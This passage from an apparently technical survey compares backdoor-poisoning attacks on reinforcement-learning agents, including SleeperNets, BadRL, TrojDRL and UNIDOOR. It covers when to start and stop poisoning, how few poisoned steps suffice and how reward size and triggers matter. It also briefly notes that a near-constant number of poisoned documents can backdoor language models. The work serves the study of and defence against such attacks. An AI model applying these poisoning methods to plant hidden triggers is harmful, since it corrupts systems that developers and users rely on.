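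The backdoor in Kalra and colleagues' driving policy generalised to bends from frames in which the expert was accelerating. But those frames made up nearly half of the recordings, so the backdoor spread from common states to less common ones. A backdoor planted in rare states would have to spread to common ones, where the agent has had the most practice at choosing the correct action. That is probably harder, but confirming it would take an experiment that compares the two directions.

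An attacker who plans to use the trigger only in the selected states doesn't need it to generalise to other states, but has to wait for a selected state to occur or find a way to cause one.

### A common state can have a rare triggered observation

An underlying state, such as the ball being near the paddle, may come up thousands of times in training, but the agent will never see it with a grey square in the corner unless the attacker puts the square there.

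In their theory for SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues pair each clean state with exactly one triggered state. There are therefore as many triggered states as clean ones, but they assume that the agent sees triggered states only when the attacker intervenes. Under this assumption, and with the rewards that SleeperNets is designed to approximate, they prove that a policy's value in every clean state is the same in the poisoned environment as in the original, regardless of what the policy does when it sees the trigger.

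An artificial trigger already provides much of the benefit that rare states seem to offer, because no clean update directly trains the response to a triggered observation and clean return doesn't depend on that response. If the agent stored a separate entry for every observation, poisoning wouldn't leak into its behavior on clean observations, and poisoning common states would be as safe for clean return as poisoning rare ones. Rare states have an additional advantage only because a neural network responds similarly to similar observations.

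*UNIDOOR* describes the triggered states as typically a small subset of the state space, but the size of that subset doesn't show whether the corresponding clean states are rare.

Some attacks confine the bad behaviour to states outside normal operation. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) describes earlier work in which the backdoored policy differs from the normal one only in states that the optimal policy never visits. The trigger alters the agent's observations to take it into those states. Without the trigger, the agent never reaches them, so the backdoor does not reduce clean return. However, the subspace sanitisation defence exploits this separation by removing the unfamiliar part of the observation.

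### Triggers that occur naturally

Rathbun and colleagues note that their assumption can be relaxed in practice, as long as triggered states are rare enough in normal training. This matters for triggers that the environment could produce itself. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) calls these in-distribution triggers and distinguishes them from simple triggers, which the environment could never produce, such as a grey corner on an Atari screen. In Breakout, an in-distribution trigger could be a particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction.

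One test of the idea used LavaWorld, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains an extra line of three lava squares. The trigger is a cross or T that the extra line forms when it meets the river. When the trigger appeared during training, the agent earned a reward only by stepping into one of the trigger's lava squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and went to the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

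With a trigger like this, the agent can do harm in normal use even without leakage, because the pattern can appear by chance and the agent correctly recognises it. The amount of harm depends on how often that happens. If the pattern appeared in 1% of ordinary LavaWorld episodes, the agent would still reach the goal about 96% of the time. If it appeared in 20% of them, the agent would do so no more than about 79% of the time. Ashcraft and Karra controlled the layouts and tested episodes with and without the pattern separately, so their results don't include this harm.

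The rarity of the underlying state matters much more here than with a grey square. A common pattern would lower the agent's clean score and might reveal the backdoor, while a very rare one might be hard for the attacker to produce on demand. Training also becomes harder if the victim's clean data contain the pattern with its normal rewards, because those examples contradict the backdoor.

An opponent can also make the trigger sequence of moves by chance. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), which proposes a defence against such triggers, classes a state as triggered if the sequence has occurred and as normal otherwise. It treats a patch on the screen as a trigger of length one. *Fox in the Henhouse* tested three-move triggers in Pong, where the opponent had three effective actions. There are only 27 such sequences, so an opponent moving at random would complete any given one about once in every 27 sets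 of three moves. Real opponents don't move at random, but they often stand still for three steps in a row, which was one of the triggers tested.

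## When in the training run to start, repeat and stop poisoning

An agent reaches different states as it improves, and an attacker can't poison a state that the agent hasn't reached yet. The attacker therefore has to decide when to poison as well as which states.

The agent's skill also changes how much reward it loses by making a mistake. At the last moment in the paddle game, a skilled agent that stays still gives up the reward of 8 it would have earned after catching the ball. A novice that would soon have lost the game anyway might give up only 1. The attacker's altered rewards favour staying still by 2, which outweighs the novice's loss but not the skilled agent's. BadRL's attack value does not reflect this difference because it assumes perfect play after the mistake.

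Attack values from early play can also distort BadRL's rule of poisoning states whose values are in the top *k*% so far. Suppose *k* is 10 and the list holds 1,000 values from early play. The agent then improves and reaches new states that all have higher values than the old ones. The first 111 new states all qualify, even the least damaging, because they make up no more than 10% of the list. If the agent instead learns to avoid dangerous positions, the high values from early play keep the threshold high, and few later states qualify.

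Q-Incept's attacker delays poisoning until the value estimates have improved. Other attackers wait to let the agent learn its real task first.

### When to start

*UNIDOOR* calls this waiting period initial freezing. The attacker watches the agent's clean return but alters nothing until the agent completes a set number of episodes or its clean return passes a threshold. *UNIDOOR* sets these at 10 episodes and 5% of the way from the worst expected return to the best. It recommends the return threshold for tasks where the agent makes no progress at first, such as those with rare rewards.

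They argue that responding to the trigger is much easier to learn than the real task, so a backdoor introduced too soon could dominate training. They tested this by removing the freeze. The table shows results averaged over three training runs, with clean performance scaled so that 1 is the best expected return.

| Tasks | Clean, with freeze | Clean, no freeze | ASR, with freeze | ASR, no freeze |
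|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six control tasks | 0.975 | 0.975 | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Three simulated robots | 0.897 | 0.944 | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Two multi-agent games | 0.944 | 1.000 | 53.3% | 17.4% |

The freeze made no difference on the control tasks and slightly worsened both results on the robots. It helped the backdoor a great deal in the multi-agent games. Without the freeze, clean performance there was perfect and the backdoor was weak, which contradicts the stated reason for the freeze, that the backdoor would otherwise dominate training and harm clean performance. The attacker uses rewards collected during the freeze to set the first backdoor reward, so the backdoor may have been weak because removing the freeze led to a poor choice of reward.

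In *TooBadRL*, the attacker waits much longer, until the agent stops improving. The attacker evaluates the agent at regular intervals and compares the latest *k* scores with the previous *k*, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test pairs the old and new scores, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines by more than chance would explain. If the *p*-value is above 0.05, the attacker concludes that performance has levelled off and starts poisoning.

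With the researchers' example of *k* = 5, a single lower score is enough to end the freeze, even if the agent is still improving. Five pairs can produce only 32 combinations of rises and falls, so even five rises give a *p*-value of 1/32, or 0.031. If only the smallest difference is a fall, the *p*-value is 0.0625, which is too high to pass the test. An agent that hasn't started learning would also look finished, since its scores are flat too. UNIDOOR's performance threshold avoids that second mistake.

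TooBadRL also tests fixed freezes lasting from 0% to 50% of training on the simulated control tasks Acrobot, BipedalWalker, Pendulum and Hopper. Without a freeze, the attack success rate rose quickly, but clean performance stayed low on all four tasks and was near zero on Hopper throughout training. On most tasks, both measures approached their best values only when the freeze exceeded 40% to 50% of training. The adaptive rule did about as well as the best fixed freeze.

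This seems to contradict the UNIDOOR result. UNIDOOR's control and robot tasks include all four of these, and clean performance there stayed high without a freeze. Kiourti and colleagues also poisoned from the beginning and trained agents that played normally, so poisoning early evidently doesn't have to ruin the agent.

The size of the backdoor reward may explain the difference. UNIDOOR compared reward rules on Hopper and found that adding 10 for the target action gave a 99% success rate but clean performance of 0.22. Using the smallest positive reward in the game gave an 11% success rate and clean performance of 0.98. UNIDOOR lowers its reward when clean performance falls behind, while TooBadRL uses a large fixed reward. TooBadRL also designs its trigger by analysing the agent's policy after the freeze. With no freeze, that policy would be untrained, so the start-time test may also have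 changed the trigger's quality.

### How often to repeat

Once the freeze ends, UNIDOOR poisons steps at a set probability or interval and adjusts only the reward. The attacker expects clean performance to rise linearly to 0.97 by 75% of the way through training, and the backdoor's success rate to reach 0.97 by the halfway point. The attacker raises the reward while the backdoor is behind schedule and the real task is not. After the backdoor has caught up, the attacker runs a binary search over the range of possible rewards, lowering the reward if clean performance falls short and raising it if the success rate does.

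The adjustments matter far more than the freeze. Without them, the success rate fell from 85.5% to 40.2% on the control tasks and from 88.8% to 1.1% on the robots. Changing the interval between poisoned steps from 16 to 64 had little effect on the control tasks, although even an interval of 64 means poisoning 1.6% of steps.

TooBadRL changes the interval instead. Both targets are normally 1, and the attacker checks them in order:

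1. If the success rate is below 0.5, divide the interval by 1 + (1 − success rate).
2. Otherwise, if clean performance is below 0.5, multiply the interval by 1 + (1 − clean performance).
3. Otherwise, leave the interval alone.

If the attacker poisons every 100th step and the success rate is 0.2, the interval shrinks to 100/1.8, or about 56 steps. If the success rate then reaches 0.6 while clean performance drops to 0.3, the interval grows to 56 × 1.7, or about 94 steps. Because the rule checks the success rate first, an attacker with a weak backdoor keeps shortening the interval even while the agent fails at its real task. The rule also doesn't save budget once the backdoor works, since a success rate of 100% leaves the interval unchanged.

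TooBadRL's ablations vary the freeze and the trigger, so they don't measure how much the changing interval contributes. Small differences in the results are also hard to interpret, because TooBadRL's combined score for success and clean performance on Acrobot is 0.946 in the main comparison but 0.999 in the tests of the freeze.

### When to stop

In the SleeperNets experiments, Rathbun and colleagues poisoned only while the measured success rate was below 100%, a rule they call annealing. The poisoning rate fell to 0.001% on Breakout, from a budget of 0.03%, and to 0.0006% on the bitcoin trader, from a budget of 0.005%. SleeperNets still reached 100% success on all six tasks and kept at least 96.5% of normal clean return.

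If these rates are averages over the whole run, and the attacker used the full rate whenever poisoning was on, then poisoning was on for only about 3% of training on Breakout and 12% on the trader. The backdoor must then have kept working through long stretches of clean training, or needed only brief further poisoning. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers didn't compare these runs with one in which they stopped poisoning permanently.

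They applied the same rule to BadRL and TrojDRL, which affects comparisons of how much poisoning each attack used. An attack that never reaches 100% success keeps poisoning until training ends, as BadRL would have done on the highway-merging task, where its success rate was 0.2%. The three attacks had the same maximum poisoning rate but could have poisoned very different numbers of steps.

Annealing requires the attacker to measure the success rate. An inner-loop attacker can do this by adding the trigger and watching what the agent does next, so every poisoned step is also a test. After poisoning stops, the attacker must still test occasionally to see whether the backdoor is fading. SleeperNets is an outer-loop attack, so its attacker would need more than the finished records to use annealing, such as a copy of the agent's current policy to test.

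The measured success rate can also lag behind the agent's actual behavior. UNIDOOR estimates it with a running average that gives each new test a weight of 1%. If the agent suddenly began taking the attacker's chosen action in every test, the estimate would take 69 tests to rise from 0 to 50% and 459 to reach 99%. An attacker who waited for a high estimate before stopping would poison more steps than necessary, and one who used the estimate to detect when the agent was forgetting the backdoor would respond late.

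### What happens after the last poisoned step

After poisoning stops, clean updates can keep weakening the backdoor, with no new poisoned steps to reinforce it. Stopping early uses less of the poisoning budget but leaves more time for the backdoor to weaken.

UNIDOOR continued training backdoored agents on clean data, for 1 million steps on Acrobot and 5 million on Pendulum. The attack's success rate fell gradually but the backdoor survived, and clean performance hardly changed. The paper plots the decline but doesn't state how much of the success rate remained.

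They also tried super-fine-tuning, which keeps changing the learning rate to erase a backdoor faster. It badly damaged the agent's clean performance, which did not recover. Their accounts of its effect on the backdoor conflict. The main text describes the success rate falling faster, while the appendix describes faster forgetting but a smaller reduction than with ordinary fine-tuning.

These agents had already finished learning their task. A backdoor might fade faster in an agent halfway through training, which still has to change a lot, but the fine-tuning experiment doesn't test this.

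Kiourti and colleagues' backdoor failed on Breakout when they bunched the poisoned steps at either the start or the end of training. Forgetting could explain the early failure, but it can't easily explain the late one, because there was little clean training left to erase the backdoor. The late attempt may have failed because the poisoned steps were too close together or because the agent had become harder to change.

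### Starting after the agent is trained

Neural networks often lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on, which is called loss of plasticity and gives an attacker a reason not to wait too long before poisoning. UNIDOOR tested the extreme case, in which an attacker downloads a fully trained agent, adds a backdoor through further training and uploads it again. The table compares success rates for a single backdoor.

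| Task | Attack during original training | Attack after training |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Acrobot | 88.5% | 75.6% |
| Lunar Lander | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| MountainCar | 72.6% | 80.8% |
| Pendulum | 82.1% | 86.6% |
| BipedalWalker | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Average | 87.0% | 74.5% |

Attacking later lowered the average by about 12 points, but BipedalWalker accounts for most of the drop. On the other five tasks, the average fell by about 4 points, and the later attack did better on three of them. Average clean performance was 0.97 for the earlier attack and 0.99 for the later one.

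The paper itself reports a drop of 10.5 points, because it compares these six tasks with an average that also includes the robots and multi-agent games. The same mismatch makes its result for agents with several backdoors misleading: it reports that attacking after training raised the success rate by 1.1 points, but on the same six tasks the rate fell by 15 points, from 84% to 69%.

### Methods that keep a network able to learn

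Methods that developers use to preserve plasticity can also affect a backdoor. Ma and colleagues tested seven of these methods with 47 backdoors, four attacks and three training runs each. They injected the backdoors either during the original training or afterwards, which gave 9,024 cases, including agents trained without any of the methods.

During the original training, the methods changed success rates only slightly. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a similar scale, had the largest effect, lowering the average success rate by 9%. When the agent was attacked, it also cut clean performance by more than 30% on Acrobot and MountainCar, where rewards are sparse, although it had little effect on clean performance without an attack.

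The effects were larger when the attacker started after training. Weight clipping, which limits the size of each weight, reduced the success rate by 17% on average but also reduced clean performance by 20%. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, reduced the success rate by 12%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the effect of clipping to a few unusually large weights that the backdoor depends on. Clipping these weights disrupts both the backdoor and what the agent learned about its real task, and the two then compete as training restores them. Early in training, the weights are smaller and the network adapts more easily, so clipping does less harm to both.

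A method called ReDo resets neurons that are barely active. Ma and colleagues found that neurons important to the backdoor often contribute little to the real task, so a reset may remove them by accident. ReDo is a particular risk for an attacker who stops poisoning early, because only continued poisoning could train the backdoor again, though the experiments didn't test that schedule.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that still work well after small changes, had the opposite effect. On the three simulated robots, it raised the success rate of attacks after training from 17.8% to 32.6%, and clean performance from 0.745 to 0.814. Combining SAM with other methods raised them to 41.8% and 0.915. Ma and colleagues suggest that some methods free up parts of a trained network for the backdoor, while SAM makes the result stable.

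A backdoor that tolerates small changes in the weights should also survive more clean training. If so, SAM would let an attacker stop poisoning sooner, but testing this would require measuring the success rate again after a period of clean training.

### Early, late and continuous poisoning compared

The table marks which claims come from experiments and which are arguments.

| Schedule | Attack success | Clean return | Budget |
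|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | Failed on Breakout when bunched (experiment) | Agent has time to recover (argument) | Saves later steps, but may need more early ones to outlast forgetting (argument) |
| Late only | Failed on Breakout when bunched at the end; 12 points lower on six tasks when started after training (experiment) | No loss on average on those six tasks (experiment) | Fewer steps remain, so the rate must be higher for the same number of examples (arithmetic) |
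| Continuous from the start | 99% to 100% on five Atari games (experiment) | Normal on Atari; near zero on Hopper with TooBadRL (experiment) | Uses the planned budget throughout (by design) |
| Only while success is below 100% | 100% on six tasks with SleeperNets (experiment) | At least 96.5% of normal (experiment) | As low as 0.0006% of steps (experiment) |

The rows come from different attacks, so differences between them may have little to do with timing. Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout test is the cleanest comparison, because it changed only the placement of the poisoned steps. In the TooBadRL test, the number of poisoned steps probably varied too, because a later start left less time to poison and the attack could change its interval during training.

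Spacing poisoned steps across the whole run is safer for an attacker who can't measure the success rate. It takes more poisoned steps than annealing, but the attacker doesn't have to know when the agent has learned the backdoor or whether it has begun to forget it.

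## How few poisoned steps are enough

By pausing whenever the backdoor was working, Rathbun and colleagues got SleeperNets down to about one poisoned step in 100,000 on Breakout. At that rate, a run of 10 million steps contains 100 examples of the trigger. There are several plausible reasons why so few could be enough:

- The trigger looks much the same every time, so the network has one distinctive feature to learn.
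- Clean training data almost never contain the trigger, so they rarely contradict the poisoned steps directly.
- The attacker can write in rewards far larger than the agent would normally earn.
- The network can apply what it learns about the trigger to states in which it has never seen it.

### Which explanations have evidence

The evidence is strongest for large rewards. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues varied the size of the altered reward on the highway-merging task while keeping the poisoning budget at 0.5%. The table shows the attack success rates.

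| Size of altered reward | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | 84% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDRL, weak version | 4% | 11% | 31% | 57% | 57% |

These rewards are very large for this task, in which an unpoisoned agent earned about 15 in a whole episode in the group's later experiments. When Rathbun and colleagues restricted rewards to the normal range in those experiments, SleeperNets succeeded only 1.5% of the time with a poisoning rate of 10%. In the earlier paper, with unrestricted rewards, it succeeded 95% of the time with a budget of 0.25%. The two papers may differ in other settings, but a fortyfold increase in poisoning didn't make up for the smaller rewards.

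More poisoning may make an attack less effective when the rewards are too small. In the tiny environment described earlier, where one action leads to a reward at every later step, each poisoned example teaches the agent that the target action is the worse choice, so more examples would only make it avoid that action more reliably. This might be why the restricted attacks did worse on Frogger when the poisoning rate tripled.

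A backdoor doesn't always need altered rewards, though. Rathbun and colleagues report that Daze, their attack for malicious simulators, works without access to rewards, matching earlier attacks on tasks with discrete actions and beating them on tasks with continuous actions. Behavioural cloning doesn't use rewards, and the red patch that Kalra and colleagues used as a trigger there worked almost every time.

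SleeperNets' 100% success rate is also good evidence that networks generalise, since it covers every state in an episode and so must include many that the attacker never poisoned.

The evidence on the trigger is less direct. Cui and colleagues found that an optimised trigger needed far fewer poisoned steps on Breakout, but they didn't optimise it to be more distinctive. Rathbun and colleagues don't measure how rare the trigger must be in clean data for an attack to work.

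The SleeperNets proofs concern the optimal policy in the poisoned environment, which takes the target action in triggered states at any poisoning rate above zero. They don't establish how many poisoned steps a neural network needs to get close to that policy, so that number has to be measured in experiments.

### Reported poisoning rates

The table lists the budget separately from the rate the attacker actually used. Clean return is a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, except for DGBA, where it compares how often the robot reached its goal.

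| Attack and task | Learning algorithm | Training steps | Budget | Rate used | ASR | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, five Atari games | Actor-critic | 80 million | 0.025% | 0.025% | 99–100% | About normal |
| BadRL, Pong and Breakout | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated separately | 0.003% | 100% | 100% |
| BadRL, Q\*bert and Space Invaders | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated separately | 0.002% | 100% | 94% and 99% |
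| SleeperNets, Breakout | PPO | Not stated | 0.03% | 0.001% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets, bitcoin trader | PPO | Not stated | 0.005% | 0.0006% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets, Q\*bert | PPO | Not stated | 0.03% | Shown only in a graph | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets, three driving and navigation tasks | PPO | Not stated | 0.5% | Shown only in graphs | 100% | 96.5–99% |
| Q-Incept, Q\*bert | PPO | 15 million | 0.1% | Not stated separately | 100% | 102% |
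| Q-Incept, highway merging | PPO | 100,000 | 10% | Not stated separately | 62% | 98% |
| DGBA, TurtleBot3 | PPO | About 410,000, after earlier clean training | 5% | 5% | 83.5% | 98% |
| Red patch, Car Racing | Behavioural cloning | Fixed dataset | 2.31% | 2.31% | About 100% | About normal |

The poisoning budget can be much larger than the amount of poisoning an attack needed, as it is for SleeperNets on Breakout and the bitcoin trader. Ma and colleagues capped every attack at 0.4% across nine tasks, but the cap doesn't show how many steps each attack poisoned.

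An attack can also stay under budget because it finds too few suitable steps. Rathbun and colleagues observed this when they ran BadRL on highway merging. Very few states had a high enough attack value, so BadRL poisoned only occasionally, which they think made the attack less effective. Its 0.2% success rate on that task may therefore be partly due to a lack of poisoned steps. On Q\*bert, BadRL also poisoned few steps at first, but its poisoning rate eventually came close to the budget.

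Offline attacks usually have much larger budgets. Even the 5% budget in *CS-GBA* is 200 times TrojDRL's rate on Atari. The figures aren't directly comparable, because an offline algorithm can train on the same poisoned transition many times, while PPO soon discards it.

### More poisoning can ruin the agent

Cui and colleagues tested BadRL on Breakout at poisoning rates of 0.3%, 0.03% and 0.003%, with the same number of training steps each time. They compared three versions of the attack:

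- **Tuned trigger:** the full attack, with an optimised trigger and the power to override the agent's actions.
- **Untuned trigger:** the same attack with a randomly shaped pattern. A simple search still chose the pattern's position and colour, so the trigger wasn't completely arbitrary.
- **No overrides:** the attacker changes only states and rewards, and the agent chooses its own actions.

The table gives returns as percentages of a normal agent's return. The last column is the clean return minus the return with the trigger, calculated from unrounded figures.

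| Version | Poisoning rate | ASR | Clean return | Return with trigger | Drop caused by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned trigger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2 points |
| | 0.03% | 93% | 84% | 36% | 47 points |
| | 0.003% | 4% | 98% | 99% | −1 point |
| Tuned trigger | 0.3% | 100% | 24% | 6% | 17 points |
| | 0.03% | 100% | 97% | 17% | 80 points |
| | 0.003% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 85 points |
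| No overrides | 0.3% | 100% | 53% | 10% | 43 points |
| | 0.03% | 82% | 96% | 19% | 77 points |
| | 0.003% | 88% | 99% | 21% | 78 points |

With the untuned trigger, the attacker has to trade normal play against a reliable response to the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the agent always takes the target action when it sees the trigger, but it can't play Breakout, so no victim would deploy it. At 0.003%, it plays almost normally but mostly ignores the trigger. Only the middle rate produces an agent that plays reasonably well and does much worse when the trigger appears.

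Even there, the backdoor isn't fully reliable. The success rate has a standard deviation of 13 points, and the average and standard deviation are what four runs at 100% and one at 67% would produce.

With the tuned trigger, poisoning 0.003% of steps already gives the attacker a 100% success rate, so poisoning more has no benefit. Raising the poisoning rate a hundredfold cuts the agent's clean return by three-quarters. The trigger then does less damage because the return is already low.

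Cui and colleagues measure damage by comparing the triggered agent with a normally trained one, which doesn't show how much of the damage the trigger causes. The untuned attack scores 100% at a 0.3% poisoning rate, even though the poisoned agent performs almost the same without the trigger.

Overriding actions seems to cause some of the drop in clean return. With 0.3% of steps poisoned, clean return was 53% without overrides and 24% with them. BadRL forces actions in the states where mistakes do the most damage, so frequent overrides probably end many points early and give the agent less practice at long rallies. But nearly half the return was lost even without overrides, so other effects, such as leakage and the altered rewards, must also contribute.

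The results without overrides are less precise. The success rate was slightly higher at a poisoning rate of 0.003% than at 0.03%, but the difference is smaller than either standard deviation. At the highest poisoning rate, Cui and colleagues report a mean success rate of 100% with a standard deviation of 15 points. This must be an error, because runs can average 100% only if all of them reach it, and the standard deviation would then be zero.

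The share of steps an attacker can poison before ruining an agent depends on what the attacker does to each step. In Kalra and colleagues' driving experiment, the attacker only added a patch to frames in which the expert accelerated and left the expert's correct actions in place. Clean performance stayed largely stable until 70% to 80% of those frames had the patch. That is about 32% to 37% of the whole dataset, more than 100 times the rate that ruined the Breakout agents. Performance collapsed completely when every acceleration frame had the patch, presumably because the policy had no examples of accelerating without it.

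### The highway-merging experiment

Rathbun and colleagues varied the poisoning budget on highway merging from 0.1% to 5% and set the altered reward to 40 for all three attacks. They also turned off the part of SleeperNets that cancels later rewards, so that its reward changes were similar in size to those of the other attacks. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by clean return as a percentage of normal.

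| Budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, weak version | BadRL, plain trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 / 99.9 | 4.7 / 98.9 | 0.2 / 100 |
| 0.25% | 95.1 / 98.8 | 5.0 / 97.1 | 0.3 / 100 |
| 0.5% | 100 / 99.1 | 57.2 / 88.7 | 0.2 / 100 |
| 1% | 100 / 96.5 | 73.0 / 82.4 | 0.2 / 100 |
| 2.5% | 100 / 98.0 | 92.1 / 89.1 | 10.9 / 99.4 |
| 5% | 99.9 / 77.4 | 83.9 / 64.8 | 37.4 / 93.7 |

The TrojDRL and BadRL labels appear to be swapped in the paper's table of these results, so the labels here follow the paper's text and its other results for the same settings.

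SleeperNets passed 95% attack success with a poisoning budget of 0.25%. TrojDRL needed ten times that budget to pass 90%, and its agents lost 11% of their clean return. Rathbun and colleagues credit the outer-loop approach, but SleeperNets also adjusts the reward before each poisoned step to protect clean behaviour, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

SleeperNets' success rate rose from 1% to 95% when the poisoning budget increased from 0.1% to 0.25% of steps. Rounding may explain part of this jump. The attack's pseudocode multiplies the budget by the length of each episode and rounds down, so a 0.1% budget allows no poisoning in an episode shorter than 1,000 steps. The attacker may therefore have poisoned far less than 0.1% of steps at the lowest setting.

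At the other end of the range, a 5% budget hurt both of the stronger attacks. TrojDRL's success rate fell by 8 points and its clean return by 24. SleeperNets kept its success rate but lost more than a fifth of its clean return on average. The standard deviation was 36 points, so the harm probably varied a lot between runs.

### Share or number of poisoned steps

These experiments can't show whether success depends on the share of steps the attacker poisons or on their number, because raising one also raises the other in a run of fixed length.

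The number of poisoned steps could matter because a network needs enough poisoned examples to link the trigger to the target action, regardless of how much clean data it also trains on. Their share of the training data could also matter, since the backdoor may fade between poisoned examples. At a rate of 0.003%, an agent that learns from batches of 2,048 steps gets a poisoned step in only about one batch in 16.

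The Q-Incept experiments hint that the number of poisoned steps matters, not only their share of training steps. A rate of 0.1% on Q\*bert allows 15,000 poisoned steps, and a rate of 10% on highway merging allows 10,000. The attack worked better on Q\*bert, even though the rate there was 100 times lower. This is weak evidence, because highway merging is difficult for other reasons, including the attacker's poor value estimates.

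The SleeperNets results suggest the same, if its runs were as long as the later ones. A 0.25% budget on highway merging would then allow at most 250 poisoned steps, and a 0.001% rate in a 15-million-step Atari run would give 150. The attack worked in both cases, although the rates differ by a factor of 250.

Research in 2025 found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to install a backdoor in language models, regardless of how much clean data they trained on. Reinforcement learning may differ because an agent's training data change as it learns, and the agent often discards old experience.

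In reinforcement learning, the spacing of poisoned steps must matter as well as their number or share. Kiourti and colleagues' bunched and evenly spaced attacks on Breakout poisoned the same number and share of steps but had different results.

Clean return may depend more on the share of training steps that are poisoned than on their number, since a few hundred poisoned steps should disturb a long run less than a short one. If so, and if attack success depends mostly on the number, longer runs are easier to poison. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned steps and clean return drops noticeably once 1% of steps are poisoned. The attacker can then poison up to 1,000 steps in a run of 100,000, which is four times as many as needed, and up to 100,000 steps in a run of 10 million, which is 400 times as many as needed.

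Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying training length and poisoning rate independently. The table shows the number of poisoned steps in each of nine possible experiments on one game.

| Poisoning rate | 5 million steps | 20 million steps | 80 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.025% | 1,250 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.00625% | 313 | 1,250 | 5,000 |

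If the share of poisoned steps determines success, the results should be similar across each row. If the number of poisoned steps determines it, the three experiments with 5,000 poisoned steps should give similar results, even though their shares differ by a factor of 16. The researchers would need to space the poisoned steps evenly, keep the trigger and rewards the same, and avoid stopping early when the backdoor works. They would also need a task and trigger hard enough for some of the nine experiments to fail.

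The agent's skill would still complicate the comparison, because an agent usually gives up less reward by taking the target action after 5 million training steps than after 80 million. Starting every run from the same fully trained agent would reduce this problem, but the results would then apply only to backdoors added after the original training.

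## How much of the success is due to selection

When an attack that chooses its steps carefully beats an older one, the choice of steps may have had little to do with it. The main attacks differ in several ways at once:

| Attack | Steps poisoned | Trigger | Reward on poisoned steps | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Regular intervals | Plain | +1 or −1 | Attacker can override it |
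| BadRL | Highest attack values | Tuned | Plus or minus the game's smallest positive reward | Attacker can override it |
| SleeperNets | Random | Plain | A fixed amount, minus what the agent earned afterwards | Attacker leaves it alone |
| Q-Incept | Random draw that favours very good and very bad steps | Plain | Highest or lowest reward seen so far | Attacker may relabel it in the record |

BadRL differs from TrojDRL in its selection rule, its trigger and usually its rewards, so its success at a poisoning rate of 0.003% doesn't show that choosing damaging states helped. Cui and colleagues attribute most of the success to that choice, but they support the claim with two example screens from Breakout. They don't compare their results with those of the same attack using randomly chosen steps.

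### Random steps can be enough

SleeperNets, which poisons randomly chosen steps in each episode, is the best evidence that an attack can succeed without selection. Rathbun and colleagues compared it with the weak version of TrojDRL and with BadRL on six tasks, using the same plain trigger for all three attacks on each task. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations after the ±.

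| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, weak version | BadRL, plain trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100 ± 0 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.3 ± 0.6 |
| Q\*bert | 100 ± 0 | 98.4 ± 0.5 | 47.2 ± 22.2 |
| Bitcoin trading | 100 ± 0 | 97.5 ± 0.5 | 38.8 ± 41.8 |
| Safety Car | 100 ± 0 | 86.7 ± 3.3 | 70.6 ± 17.4 |
| Car Racing | 100 ± 0 | 73.0 ± 46.7 | 44.1 ± 47.0 |
| Highway merging | 100 ± 0 | 57.2 ± 29.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |

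BadRL is the only one of the three that selects particular states, and it came last on every task. SleeperNets uses different rewards as well as random steps, so its lead doesn't prove that random steps are better than selected ones. It does show that an attacker who can write any reward doesn't need selection to build a reliable backdoor on these tasks, though selection could still reduce the number of poisoned steps.

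Rathbun and colleagues also varied the reward rule while still choosing steps at random. SleeperNets sets the reward on a poisoned step to

±c − αγV̂

Here c is a fixed amount that the attacker adds for the target action and subtracts for any other. V̂ is the return that the agent earned from the next step onward, and α sets how much of it the attacker cancels. On Car Racing with c = 10, the success rate was 22% when α was 0, 74% when it was 0.5 and 100% when it was 1. Changing the reward rule therefore raised the success rate by 78 points without changing how the attacker picked steps. On Breakout and Safety Car, the success rate was 100% at all three values of α.

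### Attack value compared with even spacing

Comparing BadRL with TrojDRL in the same experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of selection, because both attacks used the same trigger and the same kind of fixed reward. Rathbun and colleagues tried two reward sizes on each task and reported whichever worked better for each attack. At the same reward size, TrojDRL did better in 11 of the 12 cases.

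The exception was Car Racing with the smaller reward, where BadRL reached 44% and TrojDRL 18%. With the larger reward, BadRL reached 23% and TrojDRL 73%. These averages may depend on one or two runs. For example, one run at about 98% and two at 17% would produce BadRL's average of 44% and its standard deviation of 47 points. Two runs at 100% and one at 19% would produce TrojDRL's average of 73%.

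The two attacks differ in more than selection. BadRL often poisoned fewer steps than its budget allowed, but on Q\*bert it came close to the budget and still succeeded only about half as often as TrojDRL. BadRL may also have overridden the agent's actions, as the plain-trigger version defined by Cui and colleagues does. Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL without overrides but don't specify whether their BadRL used them.

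A more serious objection is that BadRL was tested without its tuned trigger. Rathbun and colleagues considered giving every attack a tuned trigger, but decided that this would defeat their aim of studying an attacker with limited access. Their choice makes sense for comparing reward rules, but it leaves open whether choosing damaging states helps once the trigger is easy to learn. Cui and colleagues also tune the trigger on the same states that BadRL poisons, so removing the tuning may hurt BadRL more than it would hurt an attack that chooses its trigger and its steps independently.

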